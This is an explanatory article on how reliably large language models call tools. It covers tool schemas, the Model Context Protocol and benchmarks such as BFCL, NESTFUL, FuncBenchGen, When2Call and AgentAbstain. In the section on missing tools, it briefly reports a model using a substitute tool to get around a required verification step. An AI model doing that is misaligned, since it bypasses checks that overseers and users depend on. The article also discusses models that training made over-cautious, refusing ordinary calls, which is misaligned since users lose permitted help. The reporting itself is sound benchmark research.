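# The Reliability of Function Calling and Tool Use in Large Language Models

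## How a language model calls a tool

Function calling, or tool use, lets a large language model act through other software. A language model generates text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a large amount of existing text. It can explain how to rebook a flight, but it needs tools to look up today's timetable or change the airline's records. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. An agent is a model that repeats these steps until it judges the task done.

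Without tools, a model suggests a list of steps and guesses at a situation it cannot observe, while the user carries out the steps one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Tools remove that burden, but they also let the model's mistakes take effect directly. A reader can disbelieve a wrong sentence in a chat, but a wrong tool call may already have changed someone's flight. The reliability of tool use therefore depends not only on whether the request is well formed, but also on whether the model should have called a tool at all, whether it should have asked a question first, what else the call changed, and whether the same request would work equally well tomorrow.

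### One exchange from start to end

A customer might write to an airline's chat assistant, "Please move my Boston flight, booking K7M2QX, from Friday to Saturday morning." The airline's developers have given the assistant's model four tools, for looking up a booking, searching for flights, changing a flight and cancelling a booking.

The software around the model, usually called the harness, sends it the customer's message together with a schema for each tool. A schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its purpose and the values it needs. The one for changing a flight might look like this:

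```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Moves a booking to another flight and charges any fare difference to the card on file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": { "type": "string" },
      "flight_number": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Departure date, YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "flight_number", "date"]
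  }
}
```

Software can check some of this, such as whether all three values are present and whether each is a string, but the descriptions are plain prose that the model has to interpret as a person would. According to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model receives only the schema and whatever the tool returns, never the tool's code. If changing a flight also forfeits a paid seat and the description doesn't mention it, the model calls the tool without that information.

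The model first calls the lookup tool to find out where the customer is flying from, then the search tool to see what leaves on Saturday morning. Suppose there is one suitable flight. The model now writes:

```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "arguments": {
    "booking_id": "K7M2QX",
    "flight_number": "NA214",
    "date": "2026-12-12"
  }
}
```

The values passed to the tool are its arguments. A tool call is only text, so the booking doesn't change until the harness reads the call and runs the airline's code. The harness gets back a result, such as "Booking K7M2QX moved to NA214 on 12 December. Fare difference of $85 charged." It then sends the model the whole conversation again, with the call and the result added at the end. The model either answers the customer or writes another call.

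Anthropic describes tool use as a program loop that continues as long as the model's response ends in a request for a tool. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, refuses, or reaches a length limit, so the task may be unfinished when the loop ends. For a few common tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and the developer sees only the output.

If the weather service is down or the model left out a required argument, the harness can return the error message the same way it returns a result, and let the model try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude usually makes two or three corrected attempts before apologising to the user.

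The flight change took three calls but only one message from the customer, so it is *multi-step* (several calls) and *single-turn* (one user message). A task is *multi-turn* when the user sends several messages, each of which may add to the task or change it. The flight task would become multi-turn if the customer heard about the $85 and wrote back to ask for Sunday instead. The number of messages and the number of calls vary independently, but researchers have not always distinguished the terms. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) treats the chain of calls for a single instruction as a "multi-round conversation", because each result comes back to the model as a new message.

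### The Model Context Protocol

In the example, the airline wrote its tools for its own assistant. For a long time, anyone who wanted to use the same tools in another assistant had to write the connection again. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common standard for these connections. A program that offers tools is called a server, and any harness that follows the standard can request a list of its tools, receive their names, descriptions and schemas (in the layout shown above), and send it calls. The July 2026 version removed the protocol's sessions, so each request stands alone. A server that needs to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model must include in later calls, according to the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). This is convenient for the people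 who run servers, but it adds another value that the model can omit or get wrong. The same version lets a server respond to a call by requesting a missing value or a confirmation, after which the harness sends the call again with the reply attached. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory. A model may therefore encounter tools that its developers did not have in mind when they trained it.

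### Requesting, running and using

Saying that a model "used a tool successfully" can mean that it wrote the right request, that the request ran without an error, or that the model correctly used what the tool returned. One of these can easily happen without the others.

The run can fail even if the model writes exactly the call above, because the airline's server may time out. The model might also write 13 December instead of 12. Because that date is valid and the flight has seats, the booking system would move the customer to Sunday and return a confirmation. Even if everything goes well until the last step, the model might receive a result showing that the airline charged $85 and write to the customer that the change was free.

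Error messages help with only part of this. Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from execution errors, which occur when the tool itself rejects a value or fails. The specification's example of an execution error is a departure date in the past. According to the specification, models are more likely to recover from execution errors, because the message usually contains what the model needs to fix the call. Stricter schemas can catch more mistakes before the tool runs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version of MCP allows the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing these schemas, so developers can enforce conditional rules that they often used to leave in the tool's description. But a schema cannot catch a valid date that differs from the Saturday the customer wanted.

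A model's use of a tool's result is harder to grade than the call itself. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), scored the two separately. It counted a call as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as a human annotator's call and returned the same results. It scored replies by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. Given the tool descriptions, GPT-4 got 63.7% of calls right and GPT-3.5 got 59.4%, but GPT-4's replies scored lower, at 0.37 against 0.46. The gap in reply scores may be mostly a matter of phrasing, since this measure penalizes a good answer in different words, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 misread more results. Many benchmarks of the time avoided this problem by grading only the calls, including four of the six other test sets in Li and colleagues' comparison.

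### How the flight change can go wrong

The same small request is enough to show most of the failures that researchers have since tried to measure.

| Failure | In the flight example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model cancels the booking, meaning to buy a new ticket afterwards. |
| Wrong value | It passes 13 December instead of 12 December. |
| Needless call | The customer says only "thanks, that's all", and the model searches for flights again. |
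| Missing question | Two flights leave on Saturday morning, and the model picks one without asking. |
| Lost context | The customer said earlier that they must land before noon, and the model books a flight that lands at two. |
| Unwanted side effect | The model books the right flight, but the change drops a paid seat or a companion's ticket. |
| Inconsistency | The model handles the request correctly on one run and fails on the next, with nothing changed. |

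The booking system could process every one of these calls without raising an error, so a developer who watches the logs for errors would not notice the problem. A needless call mostly adds delay and expense, since each call requires at least one round trip, but a cancelled ticket may be impossible to get back at the old price.

One common defence is to have a person check calls before they run. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show confirmation prompts. This works well for the wrong date, provided the customer reads the prompt. It helps much less with the lost seat, because the call's arguments don't mention it.

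### Where tool use came from

Researchers had connected language models to search engines and calculators before 2023, but mostly with large amounts of human labelling or for one task at a time. In *Toolformer*, published in February 2023, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues had a model produce its own training examples. The model, with 6.7 billion parameters, inserted possible calls to five tools (a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator) into ordinary text. The researchers ran the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Specifically, they kept a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on those words when it has both the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold set for each tool. After training, the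 model paused whenever it had written a call, software inserted the result, and the model continued writing. It beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on three sets of fill-in-the-fact questions. It still needed help deciding when to call a tool, so Schick and colleagues let it begin a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, rather than only when it was the most likely. They also limited it to one call per input to prevent it from calling tools endlessly.

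Benchmarks followed within months. API-Bank, in April, had 73 working tools and 314 hand-annotated dialogues. GPT-4 got 60% of its calls right overall, GPT-3.5 47%, and the original GPT-3 less than 1%, which Li and colleagues attributed to its lack of training in following instructions. A smaller model that they trained made mistakes such as leaving a placeholder where a value belonged or giving a company's name where the tool needed its stock code. In May, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, collected 1,645 calls for loading machine-learning models from public libraries and compared the structure of each call a model wrote with the calls in that collection. This let them distinguish wrong choices from inventions. On one of the three libraries, with no documentation supplied, GPT-4 was right 39% of the time and named something that did not exist 37% of the time. Their own fine-tuned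 model, Gorilla, was right 59% of the time and named something that did not exist 7% of the time. The test assessed the written calls and did not include running them, an approach that the later Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard kept in part.

ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues released in July, used live services instead. They gathered 53,190 operations from a commercial marketplace and kept 16,464, since many were broken or badly maintained. A trained retriever picked candidates for each request, and some tasks needed several tools. Because live services change and a task can have many valid solutions, the team had ChatGPT judge whether each attempt had succeeded rather than fix one correct answer in advance. ChatGPT agreed with human judges 87% of the time, which is good enough to compare models whose success rates are far apart. *ToolGate* (2026) notes that ToolBench has since become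 a standard source of tasks and data for other researchers.

Tool use became a commercial product in the time between Gorilla and ToolBench. On 13 June 2023, in *Function calling and other API updates*, OpenAI announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a function was needed and to reply with arguments that fit its schema. OpenAI also advised developers to ask users to confirm before the software sent an email or made a purchase. Anthropic at first had developers describe functions in the prompt, and later urged them to move to a structured format, which it describes as "more reliable" in *Legacy tool use*.

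Once thousands of developers had the feature, a model's ability to call a tool was no longer very interesting in itself. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes how the research question became whether models call tools dependably, over several turns, with ambiguous requests and with correctly formed arguments. The tests changed too, and some now repeat the same task to see whether the model keeps succeeding. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from fixed datasets towards simulated environments, which respond to the model's actions. For the flight change, a researcher can check the model's call with either method, but a simulated environment also lets them check the booking afterwards to see which flight the customer is on.

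## Whether a single call is correct

A tool call can be wrong even if the model was right to make one. It may be impossible to parse, or it may lack an argument that the schema requires. It may also be well formed but name the wrong tool, or pass the right tool a wrong value, as in the call that moves the Boston customer to 13 December.

Benchmarks score these levels in different ways. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) checks whether the output is valid JSON (the text format of the examples above), then whether it has the same calls and argument names as a reference answer, and finally whether it is identical to the reference. *RGFC* (2026) includes measures that need no reference answer. They check that the tool's name exists in the catalogue, that the arguments are complete, and that each value appears in the user's message. These measures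 save the work of writing reference answers, but they can misjudge a call. A model that wrongly cancelled the Boston flight would get full marks for the tool's name, because the airline has a tool for cancelling bookings. A model that gave the correct date, "2026-12-12", could lose marks because the customer wrote "Saturday".

### Comparing calls and running them

Most benchmarks therefore have someone write a correct reference call in advance. Comparing the model's call with the reference character by character would fail a model for an extra space, so *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares abstract syntax trees instead. Software parses each call into a tree, with the tool's name at the top, a branch for each argument and a value at the end of each branch. The tool's name must match exactly, all required arguments must be present with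 no invented ones, and each value must have the right type and equal one that the reference accepts. If the request needs several calls, their number must match too, according to *UniACE* (2026), which restates the rules as instructions for a model judge.

One of BFCL's test items, which Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces, concerns a loaded die. The user explains that it lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, which takes the number of trials, the number of successes and the chance of success. The reference is:

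```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

If the model gives the arguments in another order and writes 0.60 instead of 0.6, the call passes because the names and values in the tree still match the reference. If it writes "60%", the call fails because that is a string. If it writes 60.0, the call fits the schema, which requires only a number, but fails because the value is wrong. The model could also request the probability of exactly 15 rolls that are *not* sixes, with k=15 and p=0.4. The tree check marks this call wrong, even though it describes the same event with the same probability.

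The alternative is to run the call, which is how BFCL graded this item. Software runs the reference call, gets about 0.0013, then runs the model's call and compares the results. This item requires an exact match, so the call with k=15 now passes unless rounding changes the last digit.

The tree check can also reject a call when a value is right but written differently from the reference. Suppose the reference for the airline's flight search has "Boston" as the origin and the model writes "BOS". The tool's name, the argument's name and the type all match, but the value doesn't, so the tree check rejects the call unless the reference lists "BOS" as an alternative. If the airline's software accepts both values, a check that runs the two searches gets the same flights and passes the call.

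Checking a call by running it can also miss errors. If the airline has no seats on 12 or 13 December, a search for the wrong date returns the same empty list as a search for the right one. Running calls also requires a working copy of every tool, since a tool that changes flights, for example, shouldn't be tested on real bookings. A tree check needs only the schema and a reference, so it scales to thousands of functions.

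### How much the comparison gets wrong

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, studied calls that BFCL's tree check had rejected and found several faults in the check. It compared lists item by item, even where order didn't matter. It treated every argument in the reference as required, so a call that left out a default value failed. Differences in capitals, punctuation or timestamp format could also make a call fail, and the check couldn't handle an argument that was itself an object with named parts. They wrote a more tolerant check and applied both to the same outputs of GPT-5.3-chat. With the new check, the model's score rose from 84.1% to 86.7% on BFCL's own single-turn items, and on two other collections, from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K and from zero to 53.2% on ConFETTI.

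On its own benchmark, BFCL's check is off by a few points, which is tolerable unless the models being compared are only a few points apart. Elsewhere it can be useless, so an accuracy figure means little without the name of the check that produced it. When two strings of several words don't match, the tolerant check accepts them if a small language model rates their meanings as similar enough, so it might well treat two hotels in the same chain as the same hotel. Agarwal and colleagues tested the tolerant check on constructed cases and reviewed a random sample of entries by hand.

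Other benchmarks use a model to judge doubtful cases. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) first looks for an identical call, then for one that returns the same result, and finally asks GPT-4o whether the two calls mean the same thing. The second check accepts a hotel search that omits "one adult" where one is the default, and the third accepts "NY" for "New York". A model judge may, however, accept any call that sounds sensible. *PluginEval* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving the judge a human-verified reference and forbidding it to add or override requirements. The judge may use the user's request only to decide whether two values mean the same thing.

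### Forcing a valid structure

Developers don't have to leave the structure of a call to chance. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, software turns the schema into rules that determine, for any unfinished call, which tokens could still lead to a valid one. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and V is the set of tokens that the rules allow at this point, the new probabilities are

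p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summing over all s in V, if t is in V, and p′(t) = 0 if it is not.

For the flight change, the software blocks the closing brace until the model has given a booking, a flight number and a date. It also blocks misspelt argument names. The call therefore has to fit the schema, unless the model hits its length limit before finishing it.

But the guarantee covers only the rules in the schema. Suppose the airline adds a rule that dates must have the form YYYY-MM-DD, and the model has written "2026-12-1". Both 2 and 3 are valid next digits, and the software divides their probabilities by the same number, so a model that favoured the 13th over the 12th still does. Developers can narrow the choice by listing the permitted values in the schema, which works well for cabin class but badly for booking numbers. Constrained decoding can even hide a problem. If the customer never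 gave a booking number and the model starts the call anyway, it has to put something in that field, so it produces a valid call with an invented number.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

BFCL is the benchmark that developers most often cite for single calls. It comes from the Berkeley group behind Gorilla, and it was public by March 2024, when Willison noted in *13th March 2024*, a blog post, that the group's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. Its single-turn items come in four kinds:

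- *Simple*: the model has one function and must call it once.
- *Multiple*: the model has several functions and must call one of them. *ToolACE-DEV* (2025) gives the number on offer as two to four.
- *Parallel*: one request needs several calls, such as the weather in three cities.
- *Parallel multiple*: the model must choose among functions and also make several calls.

The names are confusing because "multiple" refers to the available functions, not the calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that in none of the four does one call depend on another's result. The model could therefore write all the calls in any order without seeing what the tools return.

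Experts wrote the functions and requests in the first version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and version 2 added "live" items contributed by users. According to Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) in *NESTFUL*, both versions tested single calls and sets of independent calls, checking some by comparing them with expected answers and others by running them. Version 3 added tasks with several steps and several user messages. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a separate toolkit that runs the benchmark, lists 22 categories for version 4, none of which checks a single call by running it.

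The same documentation gives the formula for the overall score:

Overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

The table sets these weights beside the number of items that EvalScope counts in each group.

| Group | What the model has to do | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | Write single or independent calls for experts' requests | 1,150 | 10% |
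| Live | Do the same for users' requests | 1,351 | 10% |
| Hallucination | Decline when no function fits | 1,124 | 10% |
| Multi-turn | Serve a user over several messages, sometimes with a function or value missing | 800 | 30% |
| Agentic | Search the web, and store and recall information | 665 | 40% |

Almost half of the items in BFCL version 4 test how well a model writes calls, but they make up only a fifth of the score. On average, one agentic item counts about seven and a half times as much as one of these. In EvalScope's sample run, Qwen-plus scored 85% on both live and non-live calls and 95% on hallucination, but 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 35.8% on agentic ones brought its overall score down to 52%. The run used only ten items per category, which is too few to judge the model by, but the weighting is the same for any model. A model's overall score can therefore change without any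 change in how well it writes calls, and an overall score from version 4 can't be compared with one from version 1.

The harder categories carry more weight. Patil and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks. Small models have since caught up on the easiest items. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model got 95.5% of simple Python calls right but only 21.9% of multi-turn tasks. Further training raised the multi-turn score to 26.6% but did not change the Python score. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also warns that a model can score near the maximum on non-live calls and still fail the multi-turn categories.

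Models still get many single calls wrong beyond the easiest items. Agarwal and colleagues gave eight models 9,746 held-out requests from five benchmarks, mostly single-turn, and scored the calls for each request with their tolerant check. GPT-5.3-chat got 75.6% right, the more expensive GPT-5.4 got 74.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano got 67.8% at about a twentieth of the cost of GPT-5.3-chat. Of two newer models they also tried, GPT-6-Luna did better than GPT-6-Sol although it is much cheaper to run. Paying for a bigger model therefore buys surprisingly little accuracy on individual calls. For 14.3% of the requests, none of the original eight models gave a correct answer. Some of those requests may be very hard, but others plausibly have a wrong reference, since Agarwal and colleagues had to correct 27% of the entries in one of the five sources before using it.

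### Values that come from earlier calls

In BFCL's single-turn items, the user's message contains most of what the model needs. In practice, a model often has to pass a value from one tool to the next, as it did with the flight number in the Boston example.

Basu and colleagues built NESTFUL from more than 1,800 such chains. One task describes a square poster 3.4 feet on a side and asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of it. The model has to call a tool to compute the square's area, then pass each result to the next tool to divide by 2, divide by pi, and take the square root, which gives 1.36 feet. GPT-4o, the best model overall, wrote exactly the reference chain 28% of the time and reached the right answer 60% of the time. The gap is mostly harmless because more than one chain often gives the right answer. The leading models succeeded about 75% of the time when only one call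 depended on another, but their success rate fell sharply when there were two or more dependencies.

These scores come from 2024 models, and the test format made the task harder. The models had to write the whole chain of calls before seeing any result, using labels such as "$var_1.result$" for values they didn't yet have, and they had only one or three examples to learn this notation from. When Basu and colleagues let the models work one step at a time, as they would in a normal harness, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 43% to 46% and Mixtral-8x22B's rose from 7% to 30%. So the notation explains many of Mixtral's failures but very few of DeepSeek's. Researchers still use NESTFUL in 2026, but its original scores are out of date.

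ComplexFuncBench is closer to ordinary use. Zhong and colleagues took 43 functions for hotels, flights, attractions, cars and taxis from Booking.com's services and had annotators produce 1,000 tasks, which need about five calls each. Many of the values in these calls are impossible to guess. To search for a hotel with a pool, for example, the model must first call another function to learn that the code for a pool is "facility::433". The 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o completed 61.0% and 60.5% of tasks, respectively. Wrong values made up a large share of the errors for all four models that the team examined closely, and 78.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. About a fifth of Claude's and GPT-4o's errors came from answering before making all the necessary calls.

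GPT-4o got 80.6% of individual calls right. If mistakes were independent, a task with five calls would succeed only about a third of the time (0.806⁵ ≈ 0.34), but GPT-4o succeeded 60.5% of the time. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in certain tasks, probably because a wrong value in an early call causes errors in the later calls that depend on it.

### FuncBenchGen

NESTFUL and ComplexFuncBench can show that chains are hard but not why, because longer real tasks also tend to differ in subject, tools and wording. A model may also have seen the tasks in training. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with FuncBenchGen, a system that generates artificial tasks at test time. FuncBenchGen appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, a summary from the researchers' own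 institute, Megagon Labs.

Each task starts from a graph that the model never sees. Its points are functions, and an arrow from one function to another means that the second needs the first one's output. The arrows never form a loop. The model gets the value of one or more starting variables, the list of functions, and the name of a variable to find. Names are nonsense, such as "func_yep", and values are random three-digit numbers, so the model can work out the order of the calls only from the functions' descriptions. For example, if one function turns a value of "type_uxe with subtype_muw" into one of "type_beo with subtype_dej", and another takes "type_beo with subtype_dej" as its input, the first has to come before the second. If the model passes a wrong value, the function returns a random wrong number instead of an error message, much as the airline's system would confirm a change to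 the wrong day.

Maekawa and colleagues could then change one thing at a time. They varied the number of functions the task requires (5, 10 or 20) and the depth, the number of arrows in the longest chain. With ten functions, a depth of 1 means that nine feed directly into the tenth, and a depth of 9 means that all ten form a single line. They also added 0, 10, 20 or 40 distractor functions that the task doesn't need. Some of these were unconnected to the solution. Others accepted a value that the solution produces, so the model could call them with a valid input and get a useless output. They generated five graphs for each combination and cut the model off at twice the minimum number of calls.

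Averaged over all depths and distractors, the models found the right value this often:

| Model | 5 functions needed | 10 needed | 20 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

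These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do much better. The tasks are also harder than most real work because they use tool names like "func_yep", which give a model much less information than names like "search_hotels". The evidence about which conditions cause errors is more likely to remain valid.

With ten functions, GPT-5's success rate fell from almost 90% at a depth of 1 to less than 30% at depths from 4 to 8. At a depth of 1, the last call still needs nine values from nine earlier results, so GPT-5 could evidently copy many values correctly. It had trouble when it also had to work out the order of the functions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better again when the functions formed a single line or nearly so, perhaps because there were fewer branches to track.

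For most of the models, distractors did the most harm when they were connected to the solution. Unconnected distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate, but GPT-5 did better with them than with no distractors. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions made GPT-5 more careful. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were few runs without distractors, only 20 for the five-function tasks. Time to reason also made a clear difference. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 succeeded on more than half of the five-function tasks when there were no distractors, but on less than a fifth when there were.

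Because the software generated every task, it could also classify every failed call automatically. It checked whether the function existed, whether the number of arguments was right, whether the model had already obtained the variable it was trying to use, and whether the value was correct. For all four OpenAI models, calls to a non-existent function and calls with the wrong number of arguments each rounded to 0.0% of errors. The highest share for any model in either category was 2.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro's calls to non-existent functions.

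Between 67% and 81% of each model's errors came from using a variable before obtaining its value. Most of the rest came from passing on a wrong value.

In one run, GPT-5 made a correct fifth call, which returned a number it would need later. On its seventh call, it called a connected distractor. Its ninth call needed three values, and GPT-5 took two from the right places but the third from the distractor, even though the fifth call had already returned the correct number.

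Constrained decoding may explain why malformed calls were so rare. The example schema that Maekawa and colleagues print has the "strict" setting turned on, which is how OpenAI's interface enforces a schema, but they didn't compare runs with and without it. GPT-5 still made 6,054 faulty calls, essentially all of them with the right structure.

Maekawa and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. Each time a function returned a result, the software also listed every variable the model had found so far, with its value. The list added no new information and included any wrong values the model had found. On five-function tasks with connected distractors or none, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The settings imply 80 tasks in each condition, so successes rose from 50 to 65, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash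 and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse. A developer can add the same reminder to an existing harness without retraining the model or changing the tools, but it gives the model a longer conversation to process.

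## Whether to call, ask or decline

Most tests of single calls assume that a correct call exists and that the user has supplied all the information it needs. Real requests may not meet these assumptions. The Boston customer might write "move my flight" without giving a booking number, or ask the assistant to trace a lost suitcase when the airline has given it no tool for that.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines four choices for a model's next step:

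- *Answer directly*: the conversation or general knowledge is enough.
- *Call a tool*: a suitable tool exists and the model already has the arguments.
- *Ask for information* (clarification): the model lacks something essential that the user has to provide.
- *Say that it cannot help* (abstention): the model lacks the ability or the access, and a question wouldn't fix that.

Asking and declining are easy to tell apart by whether the user's reply could let the model proceed. A customer who wants to change a flight can supply a missing booking number, but no reply can give the model a tool for tracing suitcases.

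Whether a tool call beats a direct answer depends on the model. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares three conditions: the model has no tool, must use the tool, or decides for itself. The tool helps on a task if the model scores higher when it must use the tool than when it has none. The third condition then shows whether the model chooses to call it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead sorts tasks by how well models do without tools. Calls on the easy tasks are mostly unnecessary, but the sorting goes out of date as models improve.

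### Four things that can be missing

The simplest gap is *missing information*, where the tool needs a value that the user hasn't given. The model doesn't always need to ask the user for it. For example, the Boston customer never said where the flight starts, and the model got that from the lookup tool.

A sensible default can also fill a gap, though benchmarks disagree about when it should. *Benchmarking Methodology*, the documentation of a leaderboard that extends BFCL, requires the model to set a minimum rating of 4.0 without asking when a user wants wireless headphones under $100 "with good reviews". *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a benchmark for in-car assistants, is stricter. When a user says "Turn on the fan" and GPT-5 finds no stored preference, the benchmark counts picking the lowest level as an error. Most drivers would probably prefer that the assistant turn on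 the fan without asking, but CAR-bench explicitly forbids the model to guess among valid options, so its scores partly measure whether a model follows that rule.

A request is *ambiguous* if it fits several complete calls, as when a user asks for the Saturday morning flight and there are two. Here too the model may be able to resolve the ambiguity by checking the current state. "Close the window" has one sensible meaning if only one window is open. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that an agent could infer from the user's history and details that only the user can supply.

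A *missing tool* is difficult to handle because another tool may seem close enough. In one of the leaderboard's tests, a user wants to book a conference room, but the model can only list calendar events and send email. It should say that it can't book rooms. When the user then tells it to book the room by email, the model has a suitable tool but lacks the recipient's address. Making such a substitution unasked is riskier. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw Claude Opus 4.7 use an alternative tool to get around a verification step that the task required.

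Finally, the model may lack *permission*. It may have all the details it needs to book the customer's flight, but not the customer's agreement to the $85 charge. Unlike a missing flight number, missing permission leaves no argument of the call unfilled, so no schema can show that it is missing. A customer who has already written "whatever it costs" has given permission, and asking again is a nuisance. Agents do respond to users' stated wishes. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, they asked a question in 78% of the action cases where the user wanted to review first, and in 16% of those where the user had told them to act.

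Unstated limits are much harder for models to handle. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. It tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Gaps in the goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs in which the agent respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would allow them to complete much of the unfinished work but would prevent few violations. This makes sense, since a model has little reason to ask about a rule it has never seen. The 73-point drop is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of leaving rules out than of poor judgement by the models.

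### How benchmarks build these cases

BFCL's irrelevance items offer the model only functions that don't fit the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. In the multi-turn missing-parameter conversations, the user leaves out a value, and the model has to ask for it before making the call. In the multi-turn missing-function conversations, a necessary function is unavailable at first, and the model has to wait until it becomes available.

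*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) found the irrelevance items too easy, because the functions often have nothing to do with the request. The check is also incomplete, because a model can pass by making up tomorrow's weather without calling a function.

The harder cases are variants of single-call items from BFCL's live set that cannot be answered without a tool. Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote the variants. For a clarification case, Mixtral rewrote the request to leave out one required argument. This was done only for tools with at least two required arguments, so that some of the request was left. For an abstention case, Mixtral wrote a related question that the tool couldn't answer, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool covers only student records. Some questions came with no tools at all. The test has 3,652 questions, each with four possible responses: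 a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and an admission that the model can't help. A direct answer is always made up, because every question needs a tool. The response to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice.

Ross and colleagues counted a model as inventing a tool whenever it chose the tool call despite having no tools. Llama 3.1 70B did this 57% of the time, Qwen 2.5 72B 23%, and xLAM 8x22B, a model specialised in tool calling, 9%. For OpenAI's models, they instead had a judge classify free-form replies, and found rates of 26% for GPT-4o and 22% for GPT-4-Turbo. Those two rates are very rough because that smaller test had only 18 questions where the model had no tools. All of these models date from 2024.

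The comparison with BFCL is more likely to last. GPT-4-Turbo got only 35.6% of BFCL's irrelevance items right, against 83.8% for GPT-4o, yet it scored slightly higher on When2Call (64.3% to 61.3%). Avoiding a wrong call and choosing the right alternative are evidently different skills. The Qwen and xLAM models often correctly avoided a call, but then answered or asked a question when they should have declined.

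Training can fix much of this but may overcorrect. When Ross and colleagues added When2Call examples to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, its rate of invented tools fell from 16% to 4.3%, but its accuracy on BFCL's ordinary live calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% because it had become too cautious. Training on pairs of better and worse responses worked better. The 4-billion-parameter model then invented tools 1.9% of the time and got 54.0% of ordinary calls right, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy.

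Liu and colleagues deal with over-caution in the scoring. AgentAbstain (July 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such that the model should act on one and decline or ask on the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero, and one that acts at random can't expect more than 25%. These are the results for four of the 17 models, in the categories closest to the four gaps above:

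| Model | Missing argument | Ambiguous action | High-stakes action | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 36.7% | 48.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 75.4% |

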